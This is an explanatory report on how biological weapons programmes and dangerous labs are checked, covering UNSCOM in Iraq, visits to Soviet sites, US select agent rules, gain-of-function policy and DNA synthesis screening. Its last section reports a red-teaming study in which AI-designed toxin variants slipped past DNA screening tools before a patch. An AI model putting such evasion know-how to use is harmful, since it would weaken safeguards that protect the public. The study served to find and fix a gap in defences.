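UNSCOM estimated production from the amount of medium Iraq had bought and from the capacity of its fermenters, and both methods gave much higher figures than Iraq's. Iraq replied that many batches had failed and that its fermenters had stood idle for long periods. UNSCOM doubted this, especially for the months after August 1990, when the plants were under orders to produce as much as they could. Iraq said that it had made 340 litres of the bacterium that causes gas gangrene, but the ingredient it could not account for would have been enough for more than 7,500 litres.

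An estimate of how much agent Iraq could have made is an upper limit. The same tonne of growth medium yields different amounts depending on the recipe, the skill of the staff and the number of spoiled batches. UNSCOM could not determine how much Iraq had actually made by measuring what was left, because Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its weapons and remaining agent in 1991, on an oral order whose date nobody could remember.

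UNSCOM's final report on these problems, published as the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands and Slovenia* (1999), concluded that a biological material balance was impossible because neither side of the balance had a firm basis.

Physical evidence did help to test Iraq's story. In 1998 inspectors sampled fragments of missile warheads at the site where Iraq said it had destroyed them. Iraq had declared that five warheads contained anthrax, but laboratories found traces of it on the remains of at least seven. Iraq then changed its account, as it had done repeatedly before.

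| Iraq's account of its 25 warheads | Botulinum toxin | Anthrax | Aflatoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1995 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Shortly afterwards | 13 | 10 | 2 |
| Declaration of September 1997 | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| July 1998, after the sampling | 5 | 16 | 4 |

Iraq's declared total of 25 biological warheads never changed, although nearly everything else in its account did. UNSCOM thought that Iraq had deduced the individual figures without records. Even the total rested on a single document that did not clearly refer to biological warheads. Samples showed that the 1997 declaration was wrong, but they could not establish the true numbers or rule out additional warheads.

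In August 1998, Iraq said that UNSCOM should either prove that banned weapons remained or declare its work finished. UNSCOM refused. The Security Council's resolutions required Iraq to make a full disclosure and UNSCOM to verify it, and only Iraq knew where the missing evidence was. This division of labour was reasonable, but it left no way to finish if the records no longer existed, because a government that had destroyed everything, including its documents, would have looked much like one that was still hiding something.

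### From missing medium to a missing arsenal

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), resumed inspections on 27 November 2002 and carried out more than 700 in under four months. It found no evidence that Iraq had restarted a biological weapons programme. In March 2003, UNMOVIC compiled a long list of unresolved questions, based on UNSCOM's 1999 report and material from its own archive. It reported a strong presumption that about 10,000 litres of anthrax had not been destroyed and might still exist.

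By then, much less of the growth medium was unaccounted for. The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, found from both commissions' final reports that nobody had verified the use, loss or destruction of about 2,160 kilograms, roughly a twentieth of what Iraq imported in 1988. UN inspectors had overseen the destruction of 17,750 kilograms.

American intelligence analysts, by contrast, wrote as though Iraq certainly had stored biological weapons (BW) material and only its nature and amount were in doubt. *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved by UNSCOM Accounting*, part of a US Senate report on pre-war intelligence, takes its heading from a sentence in the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq. UNSCOM's accounts did not support that assumption. They showed that Iraq might have produced more before 1991 than it admitted, but not that it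 still had the surplus in 2002.

After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group (2004) searched Iraq and found no biological weapons stockpile. It judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its stockpile in 1991 and 1992. The group thought some of Iraq's work from the 1990s, such as research into making its own growth medium, suggested that it meant to resume the programme one day. It had no direct evidence that anyone had used this medium to produce anthrax.

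UNSCOM's suspicions about past production look fairly well founded. A former member of the programme told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq had made much more anthrax than it declared, and that about 550 kilograms of an ingredient Iraq had listed as "lost" had gone into the undeclared batches. This is one man's testimony, but it fits the discrepancy UNSCOM had found. UNMOVIC's presumption about existing stocks turned out to be wrong, though it had been careful to call the items unresolved, and its inspectors had found nothing.

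Another informant shows how badly human sources can mislead. A chemical engineer claimed that Iraq had built seven mobile units for producing biological agents in order to evade UN inspections, and he named six locations. The Iraq Survey Group later described his reliability as highly questionable. His story was detailed and would have explained why inspectors kept finding nothing at fixed sites. But the lack of findings gave it little support, because inspectors would also have found nothing if Iraq had no biological weapons program.

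### Visits to the Soviet programme

The Soviet case also began with a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a research institute in Leningrad and fled to Britain in late 1989. He described a huge weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. American and British intelligence had suspected something of the kind for years, but a 1979 anthrax leak from a weapons plant at Sverdlovsk had led to no concerted international response. Pasechnik's account persuaded President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher to confront Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited their experts to visit.

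David Kelly took part in all the visits that followed and described them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002). The official visit reports were still secret when he wrote, so the paper is one participant's account. Kelly was an adviser to the British government, but he is frank about the failures on his own side.

The two sides negotiated at length over the number of sites, the duration of visits, recording and vaccinations, which gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the American and British team visited four Biopreparat institutes. At Obolensk, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing aerosols. At Koltsovo, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said that a set of enclosed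 milling machines was for grinding salt.

The visitors probably learned more from the exchange about smallpox than from the equipment. Aerosol chambers and mills have peaceful uses, but an institute with an innocent project has no obvious reason to contradict its own scientists' description of it. The visitors could judge such answers because Pasechnik, who had worked in the system, had told them what to expect. A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek), had been a deputy director of Biopreparat and had taken part in the early visits on the Soviet side. After he reached the United States, he confirmed that the Soviet hosts had deceived the visitors.

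In December 1991 a Soviet team visited four American sites, including the army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, but old fermenters, bunkers and filling lines remained. The visitors claimed these showed that the Americans were keeping a weapons capability in reserve. Kelly dismisses this claim as an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations. He is probably right, given how dilapidated much of the equipment was, but the episode shows how easily a suspicious visitor can present an abandoned building as a threat.

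After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia, Britain and the United States formalized the visits in a joint statement of September 1992, known as the Trilateral Agreement. Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time. The American and British teams went to Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk and, for a second time, Obolensk in October 1993 and January 1994. At the three new sites they saw large production halls in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers, containment stricter than the current work required, and space for filling weapons.

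The restrictions still increased. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations of concern, but the Russians defined each "site" by its legal owner, so the visitors could enter a neighbouring building only if they gave up one of their remaining visits. Later rules limited each visit to two days and required the two sides to agree on its purposes beforehand. The Russians never admitted the visitors to their military biological sites. This refusal mattered most because, in Kelly's view, Biopreparat was only the periphery of the programme.

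The process stopped for several reasons. Russia insisted on equal numbers of return visits, although Western governments had questions about far more sites in Russia than Russia had about sites in the West. At a meeting in October 1994, Russia's account of its past programme fell well short of what its partners expected. Washington and Moscow also had many other matters to settle, and agreement was more likely on some of them. The talks produced nothing after October 1995. The last step was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the US Secretary of State never answered.

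Kelly concludes that the visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites they covered and supplied evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty from 1975 to 1991. He also thinks they encouraged President Yeltsin to admit this in 1992. The visits produced no "smoking gun", in his words, and did not establish whether Russia had stopped violating the treaty. Some buildings changed to civilian use, but Kelly could not tell how much the visits contributed. He attributes the change at Obolensk to Russia's economic collapse.

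### Managed access at a British drug company

Russia's return visits included some to private companies, and these visits best show what an innocent host has to fear from inspection. The agreement introduced managed access, and a Russian visit to Evans Medical in Liverpool in March 1994 shows how it worked.

Under the agreed procedure, the visiting government first had to submit an "expression of concern" stating what it thought was wrong. Russia's concern was that Evans made anthrax. This gave Evans a specific claim to answer, so it did not have to prove itself innocent of everything. Advisers from the British foreign and defence ministries helped the company with the visit.

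When the visitors arrived, the host had to brief them on the site's products, research and safety rules, and provide staff authorized to discuss its past. The visitors then asked to see particular rooms or equipment. The rules restricted audio and video recording and the taking of samples, because recordings and samples could reveal trade secrets. In such a system, a host that refuses a request should offer a substitute. For example, a firm that wants to hide the settings on a fermenter could cover the control panel and instead show the cleaning log and the product's delivery records. The visitors then have to decide whether the substitute resolves their concern or could still leave a violation hidden.

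Evans explained that it had packaged anthrax vaccine made by another organisation for British troops in the Gulf War, and that this work had since ended. Kelly reports that the company handled the Russian requests comfortably and showed that it had never done anything the treaty forbids. He does not record whether the Russians agreed.

The visits a month earlier to two Pfizer sites in the United States, in Vigo, Indiana, and Groton, Connecticut, went less smoothly. The government had equipped the Vigo plant during the Second World War to produce anthrax and fill weapons. Pfizer had 48 hours' notice and worried so much about its proprietary information that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to harm Pfizer's commercial interests, and he mentions no secret that leaked. But the dispute alarmed the American drug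 industry, and he counts the industry's hostility among the reasons the US rejected the protocol in 2001. Companies can have reason to oppose inspections even when no secrets leak, because they bear the risk and get little in return.

Several governments also rehearsed inspections. In 1993 Britain practised at a pharmaceutical pilot plant, and Canada and the Netherlands practised together at a large vaccine factory. Britain and Brazil held a joint practice visit in 1996. Such rehearsals are a good way to find out which questions staff can answer without exposing a plant's secrets. They are much less useful for estimating the chance of catching a violator, because the hosts volunteered and wanted the visit to succeed.

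Managed access needs that cooperation. In Russia, it became another reason to refuse entry, and Kelly warns that its abuse can create new suspicion. A refusal means little by itself, because a drug company with a new process and a weapons laboratory will both want to keep visitors out of certain rooms. Inspectors have to judge how well the rest of the evidence fits the explanation, which is why the teams in Russia depended so heavily on defectors. The rules also put honest companies at a disadvantage. Kelly observed that Russian government institutes were clearly ready for their short-notice visits, while the visits to private firms in the West were much closer to a surprise.

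### When somebody alleges an attack

All these inspections looked for a programme before anyone could use its products. A government that believes an attack has already happened can turn to the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for chemical, biological and toxin weapons, which the General Assembly established in 1987. The chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague now handles most chemical cases, so the mechanism's recent preparations have concentrated on biology, as UNODA's *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* explains.

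Any UN member can ask for an investigation. According to the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF, 2026), the requesting state must present sufficiently convincing evidence that an attack may have taken place. The Secretary-General alone then decides whether to investigate, so no permanent member of the Security Council can veto the inquiry. Because there is no standing team, the Secretary-General assembles one from experts nominated by governments and sends it to the scene. The team interviews witnesses and records who has held each sample at every stage, so that nobody can later claim it was switched. Nominated laboratories test the samples, and the Secretary-General reports the results to all member states.

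A biological attack leaves patients, contaminated places and a date when people began to fall ill. Investigators can compare the strains from different victims, map where the victims had been and check whether the pattern fits a natural outbreak. They don't have to infer a laboratory's purpose from its equipment but, unlike the inspectors at Al Hakam, they have to consider whether an epidemic arose naturally. Even solid evidence of a deliberate release may not show who was responsible. Investigators also have to reach the area quickly, before patients recover or die and the traces fade.

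Only an allegation of use can trigger the mechanism, so neither UNSCOM's discovery that growth medium was missing nor Pasechnik's testimony would have done so. An accident like the one at Sverdlovsk would not trigger it either, unless a government alleged that the release was an attack.

The readiness of the Secretary-General's Mechanism is hard to judge, since no Secretary-General has yet used it to investigate a suspected biological attack. In July 2026 its roster contained 649 qualified experts, 139 expert consultants and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General’s Mechanism* (2026). Far fewer people have trained for a mission. The basic course in Johannesburg that month took 16 experts and was the seventh since 2022. If earlier courses were similar in size, about 110 people have attended one, or roughly one in six of the experts on the roster. Voluntary contributions,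 including $847,500 from Britain in March 2026, pay for the preparations.

According to IDSA (2025), an Indian defence institute, a full-scale field exercise in Berlin in 2022 tested whether a team could deploy quickly and do its work. Berlin had a cooperative government and safe streets, but a real mission might have to work in a war zone, among people who have already heard several false accounts of what happened. The Stimson Center's *Report of a Workshop on Preparing for Biological Weapons Investigations in Non-Permissive Environments* (2026) advises planners to assume that they will lack secure access and reliable information. UNODA already teaches first aid and how to respond to captivity in its courses, and scheduled a pilot simulation exercise in Brindisi, Italy, for 30 November to 4 December 2026.

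## Who checks high-containment laboratories today?

The Secretary-General's Mechanism can be used only after an allegation, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. National regulators therefore do nearly all the routine checking of high-containment laboratories, and they look for accidents, thefts and reckless experiments. They have more power over the sites they inspect than UNSCOM had. A regulator can refuse a licence, vet the staff and close the building, and the laboratory cannot object on grounds of sovereignty. But the regulator works for the same government that would run any weapons programme, so other countries learn little from its clean inspection reports about whether that government complies with the convention.

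### The Select Agent Program

In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates a list of pathogens and toxins, called select agents, that includes the causes of anthrax, plague, Ebola and foot-and-mouth disease. Congress passed the law that led to the program in 2002, a year after letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, and the program began work in 2003. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) handles those that threaten livestock and crops. Universities, companies and government laboratories must all register before they work with a select agent, and unregistered possession can be a crime.

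An applicant to the Federal Select Agent Program declares its buildings, the agents it wants, the people who will handle them, the work they will do and the rooms they will use. Inspectors check this on site before the program issues a certificate, which the laboratory must usually renew every three years. At the end of 2024 there were 230 registered institutions, 36% of them academic and 17% commercial, according to the program's annual report for that year, published in September 2025. The program must also approve changes to a registration, and in 2024 it approved 960 amendments, more than half of them revisions to the description of the research. One of the seven new registrations approved that year had been pending since 2019.

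Anyone seeking access to a select agent must first pass an FBI records check, which is valid for three years. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had clearance. The FBI disqualified 18 applicants that year, seven because they were in the country unlawfully and six because of a serious criminal conviction. Four of the 18 appealed, and all four lost. A records check does not protect against misuse by a trusted employee with a clean record. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had worked lawfully with anthrax for years, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died before any trial, so no court tested the case.

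Laboratories also keep inventories and need approval before each transfer. An inspector can check the inventory against the freezer and ask about missing or extra tubes. But the inventory cannot rule out an unrecorded culture grown from a recorded one.

The program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, enough to visit each institution about once every 14 months, and inspectors can arrive unannounced. There are few enough institutions that inspectors can visit them all, so finding a single violator doesn't depend on random sampling. If inspectors find serious problems, the laboratory must fix them within 30 days or agree to a longer corrective plan. The program can also suspend or revoke a registration, refer the laboratory for fines, or notify the FBI. In 2024 it suspended or revoked no registrations, referred one institution over its inventory and records, and sent 14 matters to the FBI.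 The program takes the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules. That is plausible, but the figures would look similar if inspectors preferred to negotiate corrections.

Inspections also depend on an annual budget. The program aims to send each laboratory its final inspection report within 30 business days, and APHIS noted that both agencies had for years met this target at least 95% of the time. In 2025, when government funding lapsed in the autumn, the program issued 88% of its 164 final reports on time (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

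### What 273 releases can show

Anyone who holds a select agent must immediately report a theft, loss or release. In 2024 the program received no reports of theft, nine of loss and 273 of release. In one of the nine losses, the missing material was later found. The program attributed the other eight to record-keeping errors.

The program counts as a "release" any exposure of a worker and any escape from the primary barrier, such as a spill outside a safety cabinet, a needlestick or a bite from an infected animal. None of the 273 releases made anyone ill or spread outside a laboratory.

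Unregistered laboratories, including hospital and diagnostic laboratories, reported 190 of the 273 releases. A technician there may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and learn only later that it contained a select agent. Of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment after a release, 876 worked at unregistered sites. The number of reports therefore largely reflects how often dangerous infections turn up in ordinary medicine. Registered laboratories reported the other 83 releases, and the program's breakdown implies that about half of those carried little or no risk of exposure.

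Trends are harder to interpret. An official report for 2018, quoted in Judicial Watch's *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at US Labs*, listed 193 releases, 66 of them from registered laboratories. Registered laboratories therefore reported about a quarter more releases in 2024 than in 2018, although the number of these laboratories has mostly been falling. They may have had more accidents, or staff may have become more willing to report small ones, which is what a regulator wants. To find out which, one would need to know how many hours people worked with the agents and how many accidents went unreported.

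Some mishaps go unreported. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from a select agent, and the university did not report it at the time. An activist group, the Sunshine Project, found out the next year by requesting the university's records. The CDC then suspended the university's select agent work, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. Before the group requested the records, the lack of a report would have looked like a good safety record. A laboratory that reports several needlesticks a year may well be safer than one that reports none.

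### Anthrax that was supposed to be dead

In June 2014, staff at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta prepared anthrax samples with a method that did not reliably kill the bacteria, then sent the samples to colleagues working under lower containment. Dozens of people may have been exposed, though none fell ill. Because the CDC owns laboratories as well as regulating them, APHIS inspected this one.

The following year, a commercial laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that the US Army had sold to it as dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which had sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories around the world over 12 years.

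Dugway was a registered site with cleared staff and regular inspections, but these measures did little to stop it from shipping live agent as dead. The select agent rules stop applying once an agent is dead, so the recipients needed no registration, clearances or special rooms. Whether those safeguards applied depended on a test that Dugway performed on its own product. A customer, not an inspector, discovered the problem.

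In 2016, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how often laboratories had failed to kill pathogens they believed were dead. The Federal Select Agent Program knew of 10 cases between 2003 and 2015, and the GAO found 11 more. The program could not count cases reliably because its reporting form had not required laboratories to identify them. Regulators have since required laboratories to validate their methods of killing select agents and to keep records of the results.

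### A warehouse in Reedley

Regulators knew the Dugway site existed, but they did not know about a laboratory in Reedley, a small city in California. In December 2022 a local code enforcement officer there noticed a garden hose attached to a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found the unlicensed laboratory, which belonged to Prestige Biotech, a company that dealt in COVID-19 and pregnancy tests.

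A US House committee investigated and published its report in November 2023. The warehouse held about a thousand laboratory mice and thousands of vials, some labelled as HIV, malaria, tuberculosis or the virus that causes COVID-19. One freezer was labelled "Ebola". The CDC visited, identified at least 20 potentially infectious agents from the labels, and said it had seen no sign of select agents. According to the committee, the CDC declined to test the samples. The local authorities then had the material destroyed, so nobody can establish what the unlabelled vials contained. Federal prosecutors charged the owner in 2023 over the test kits, not the pathogens.

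If the labels at Reedley other than "Ebola" were accurate and complete, the company had nothing it was obliged to declare to the Select Agent Program, because HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and the COVID-19 virus are not on the program's list. It also had no federal research grant, so the conditions that come with grants did not apply. The company broke local and state rules, but nobody had the job of looking for laboratories like it, and more inspections of the 230 registered institutions would not have helped.

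Select agents have been discovered at unregistered facilities at least 100 times since 2003, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a summary of a federal notice. In 2024 the agencies proposed in the Federal Register to add explicit requirements for reporting such discoveries. This would produce better statistics about the vials that people happen to find and choose to report, but a company that wants to stay hidden would not report itself.

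### Who decides that an experiment is too dangerous?

The select agent rules mostly govern who may hold a pathogen and how, and cover less of what scientists do with it. Some experiments need advance permission, but the program received only two such requests in 2024 and approved both. The political argument has been about gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Scientists do some of this work to learn which natural strains might cause the next pandemic, or to test vaccines. Critics think the danger from the new strain outweighs the knowledge gained.

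US oversight of this work has changed twice in two years. A May 2024 policy sorted risky projects into two categories. Category 1 covered dual-use research with listed agents, and Category 2 covered work that could give a pathogen enhanced pandemic potential. Researchers would assess their projects first, a committee at their institution would review the assessment, and Category 2 projects would also go to the federal department funding them. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ordered officials to replace the policy within 120 days.

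The University of Maine told its researchers that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had announced it would end support for such work in countries of concern and wherever oversight was inadequate, and suspend the rest. The government then missed its own deadline for a replacement policy. A former NIH contractor who had reviewed drafts told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out in late July 2026, almost eleven months late.

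The new policy bans federal money for any experiment that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or helping it resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. It requires extra review for "potential" cases, where such an outcome is only possible. It also drops the list of pathogens, so, like the convention's general purpose criterion, it covers agents that nobody has thought to list. But honest reviewers can disagree about what counts as a "substantial risk".

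The scientist first classifies the experiment and must attest in writing whether it falls into either group. An official at the institution certifies the application. If the work might qualify, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps write a risk assessment and a plan to keep the experiment from becoming prohibited research. The funding agency checks the attestation on every proposal it is considering. Work that might qualify then goes to a single independent review body for the whole government, which should make a recommendation within about 90 days, or within 30 for emergencies and urgent national security work.

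Everything else therefore depends on the judgement of the scientist who wants the grant. This has some justification, because nobody else knows the experiment as well. The obvious weakness is that the scientist may wrongly declare a project harmless. Each year the review body may audit up to 25% of all declarations that a project is harmless, known as negative attestations, chosen at random. If it audits the maximum, a single false attestation has a 25% chance of being checked, and an institution that makes five has a 76% chance that at least one will be. But the body may audit fewer, and an auditor who has the paperwork may still accept a wrong answer.

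If work under way might meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act. This may matter more than the audits, because the Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over false claims for federal money and keep part of what the government recovers. A laboratory technician who knows that an attestation is false may therefore have a financial reason to report it.

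The largest gap in oversight is privately funded research. An institution that takes federal life sciences funds must look for gain-of-function work funded by others and report it to its main federal funder each year, but the policy does not forbid that work. Institutions without federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the same procedures. The U.S. government concedes in a footnote that stopping all such research would require new legislation.

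| US rules | What they cover | Who makes the first judgement | Do they bind a laboratory with no federal money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent regulations | Listed pathogens and toxins | Federal inspectors | Yes |
| NIH biosafety guidelines | Genetically engineered material, at institutions NIH supports | The institution's biosafety committee | No |
| July 2026 policy | Experiments that could make any pathogen more dangerous | The scientist | No |

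It is too early to say how well the policy works. It set deadlines of mid-October 2026 for the government to create the review body and mid-January 2027 for institutions to form their committees. Its deadline for the agencies' own guidance is 120 days in one place and 180 in another. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the reviewers are in place. The infectious disease specialists in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) worry that the restrictions will stop carefully regulated research that the country needs to prepare for outbreaks.

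Accident reporting is patchy for similar reasons. NIH's current guidelines require immediate notice of an actual or possible exposure at biosafety level 3 or 4, but only in research with engineered genetic material. Neither these guidelines nor the select agent rules cover an accident with an ordinary tuberculosis culture. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending the agency's rules to all biohazards. According to a comparison table from NIH (2026), the draft would require institutions to report every incident at level 3 or 4, every confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection, and any release that could endanger the community. The public comment period ended on 19 October. The new rules would still be a condition of NIH support, so they would not cover another laboratory like the one in Reedley.

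### Britain, China and the missing register

The Health and Safety Executive is Britain's main regulator for laboratory safety. Its rules apply to any employer, whoever pays for the research. Employers must notify it before starting work with the more dangerous pathogens and get its consent for the riskiest genetic modification. Specialist police check security.

The system took its present form after foot-and-mouth virus escaped in 2007 from a site at Pirbright shared by a government-funded institute and a vaccine company. The virus most likely escaped through leaking drains, and it infected cattle nearby. The agriculture ministry had licensed and inspected the site while also paying for much of its research. An official review recommended separating these roles, and inspection passed to the Health and Safety Executive.

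China's written rules are stricter than those of the United States. Laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4 need national accreditation, and the authorities must approve particular projects with highly dangerous pathogens. The Biosecurity Law of 2021 also forbids individuals to set up pathogen laboratories. Even so, in 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a Beijing institute where staff had apparently worked with virus they wrongly believed was dead. Nine people fell ill and one died. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou used expired disinfectant on its exhaust, and more than 10,000 people tested positive for brucellosis.

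Outsiders cannot make much use of whatever Chinese regulators know. A World Health Organization (WHO) advisory group on the origins of COVID-19 asked China for information about work and safety conditions at laboratories in Wuhan. The group reported in 2025 that it had not received what it needed to judge whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. China may have inspected those laboratories thoroughly, but inspections that nobody else can examine do not settle international suspicion.

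No official worldwide list of high-containment laboratories exists. In 2023, the Global BioLabs project, run from King's College London and George Mason University, counted 69 biosafety level 4 laboratories in 27 countries. Of these, 51 were operating and the rest were planned or under construction. In 2021, the project found that only three of the 23 countries then on its list had national policies on dual-use research: Australia, Canada and the United States. Level 3 laboratories are far more common and much harder to count. In the United States, 181 institutions have level 3 laboratories approved for select agents under the Select Agent Program, but a level 3 laboratory that works only on tuberculosis may not be included in that figure.

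### Two freezers of smallpox

International inspectors visit two high-containment laboratories. After smallpox was eradicated, states agreed to gather the remaining virus in two places, now the CDC in Atlanta and the Vector institute at Koltsovo in Siberia. WHO normally sends a team of outside experts to each every two years to examine containment, security and the handling of the stocks, and it publishes the reports. A WHO committee also reviews proposed experiments with the live virus.

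Koltsovo, where the 1991 visitors heard conflicting accounts of smallpox work, has stayed open to WHO, although Russia later stopped admitting British and American teams. This is partly because WHO's experts ask easier questions, such as whether the air filters work and the freezers are secure, rather than what the institute did in the 1980s. Russia and the United States also have only one site each to open, so they have no reason to repeat the Trilateral dispute over the number of visits. Both sites belong to governments, so trade secrets are much less of a concern.

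Regular inspections also help the United States and Russia argue that they can be trusted to keep the virus for now. Many WHO members have wanted the last stocks destroyed for decades, and the World Health Assembly has described keeping them as temporary.

The inspections cover only the declared stocks. In July 2014, government scientists clearing out a cold-storage room on the NIH campus near Washington found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, at least two of which contained live virus. The United States reported the find, and WHO representatives later watched the vials' destruction. Nobody suspects that the vials were hidden deliberately, but even a perfect inspection in Atlanta could not have found them.

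### Who may keep poliovirus?

Polio poses the same problem on a larger scale. Two of the three wild poliovirus types have been declared eradicated, type 2 in 2015 and type 3 in 2019, but a laboratory or vaccine factory could reintroduce either one. Countries have promised to search their laboratories for poliovirus and either destroy what they find or confine it to a few "poliovirus-essential facilities" that make vaccines or do important research.

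These facilities need certificates from a national authority, which audits each one against WHO's containment standard, including its rules on access, waste water and the vaccination of people nearby. The authority can issue a certificate of participation, then an interim certificate, and finally a full one, and an international commission must endorse each. Several dozen facilities have entered the scheme, which has run years behind its original timetable because rebuilding a vaccine factory is expensive.

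Governments accept these audits for reasons that would not easily apply to weapons inspections. They have spent decades and billions of dollars getting rid of polio and do not want it to return. A company gets a recognised right to keep handling the virus, and the auditors who enter its plant answer to its own government. Most importantly, nobody has to accuse anyone, because a factory that fails an audit has a practical fault to fix, such as a drain.

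The scheme has the usual weakness of relying on facilities to notice their own failures. The Netherlands addresses this by regularly testing sewage near facilities that handle poliovirus. In late 2022, Dutch scientists found wild type 3 poliovirus in a sample from Bilthoven, where a factory makes polio vaccine. They traced it to an employee who had no symptoms and had not known they were infected. The employee then isolated until the virus had cleared.

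## Can dangerous biological work be detected from purchases and traces?

The Dutch sewage test found the infected worker at Bilthoven without anyone having to enter the vaccine factory. Outsiders can also get other evidence without entering a laboratory, because laboratories buy materials from companies that keep records, their staff publish papers, and escaped pathogens leave genetic material behind. Iraq's purchases of growth medium showed UNSCOM that the country was hiding something, but not which bacteria it had grown. An order for synthetic DNA reveals much more, because it contains the genetic sequence the customer wants.

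### How a supplier screens a DNA order

A biologist who needs a particular gene can send its sequence to a company, which builds the DNA and mails it. The Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* points out that a supplier learns from each order what the customer wants and who the customer is, both of which are used in screening.

The company's software first compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It checks both the DNA itself and the protein the DNA would produce, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*. If the closest match is a "sequence of concern", meaning one that contributes to disease or poisoning, the software flags the order. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes this as a rule-out test, which is meant to clear harmless orders with high confidence. A flag means only that the software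 could not clear the order.

The company also checks that the customer exists, works at a real institution and has a plausible use for the DNA. US health department guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends verifying everyone who will receive a sequence of concern and recording each transfer. A human reviewer then looks at flagged orders. A vaccine laboratory has an obvious reason to order one gene from the Ebola virus, and an email to its biosafety officer may be enough to confirm it. The company can ship the order, hold it until the customer answers questions, or refuse it. Its records may also help investigators if the DNA turns up somewhere it should not be.

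Reviewers spend much of their time on false leads because dangerous organisms also have many harmless genes. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a study of BLAST, the leading program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly pointed to a sequence of concern. The number of flagged sequences also depends on how "concern" is defined. In *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening*, it rose 4.5-fold when screening extended beyond the US list of select agents, as newer federal guidance recommends. A company that adopts the wider definition will catch more dangerous sequences but will also need more reviewers.

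### How well the software works

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent the developers of several screening tools a set of sequences without revealing which were dangerous. Every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified at least 97% of all sequences correctly, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025). Most disagreements involved a single tool, often because its developers defined "concern" differently.

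AI-designed proteins were a harder test for DNA screening. A team led by Microsoft researchers used freely available AI design software to generate about 76,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through screening tools. The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tools could not reliably detect the altered versions. One tool caught only about 23% of them, according to *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* in the trade publication eWeek.

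The team worked discreetly with the tools' developers for ten months before publishing. Together they wrote a patch and distributed it to DNA companies worldwide, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. eWeek reports average detection of 72% after the upgrades. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper, gives 97%, but only for altered proteins that computer predictions rated more likely to work. The 97% figure is more relevant to safety because a toxin that no longer works is harmless, but it depends on the predictions, since the team never made any of the proteins. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins offered mildly reassuring evidence that the design software tested might not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and get past the patched tools.

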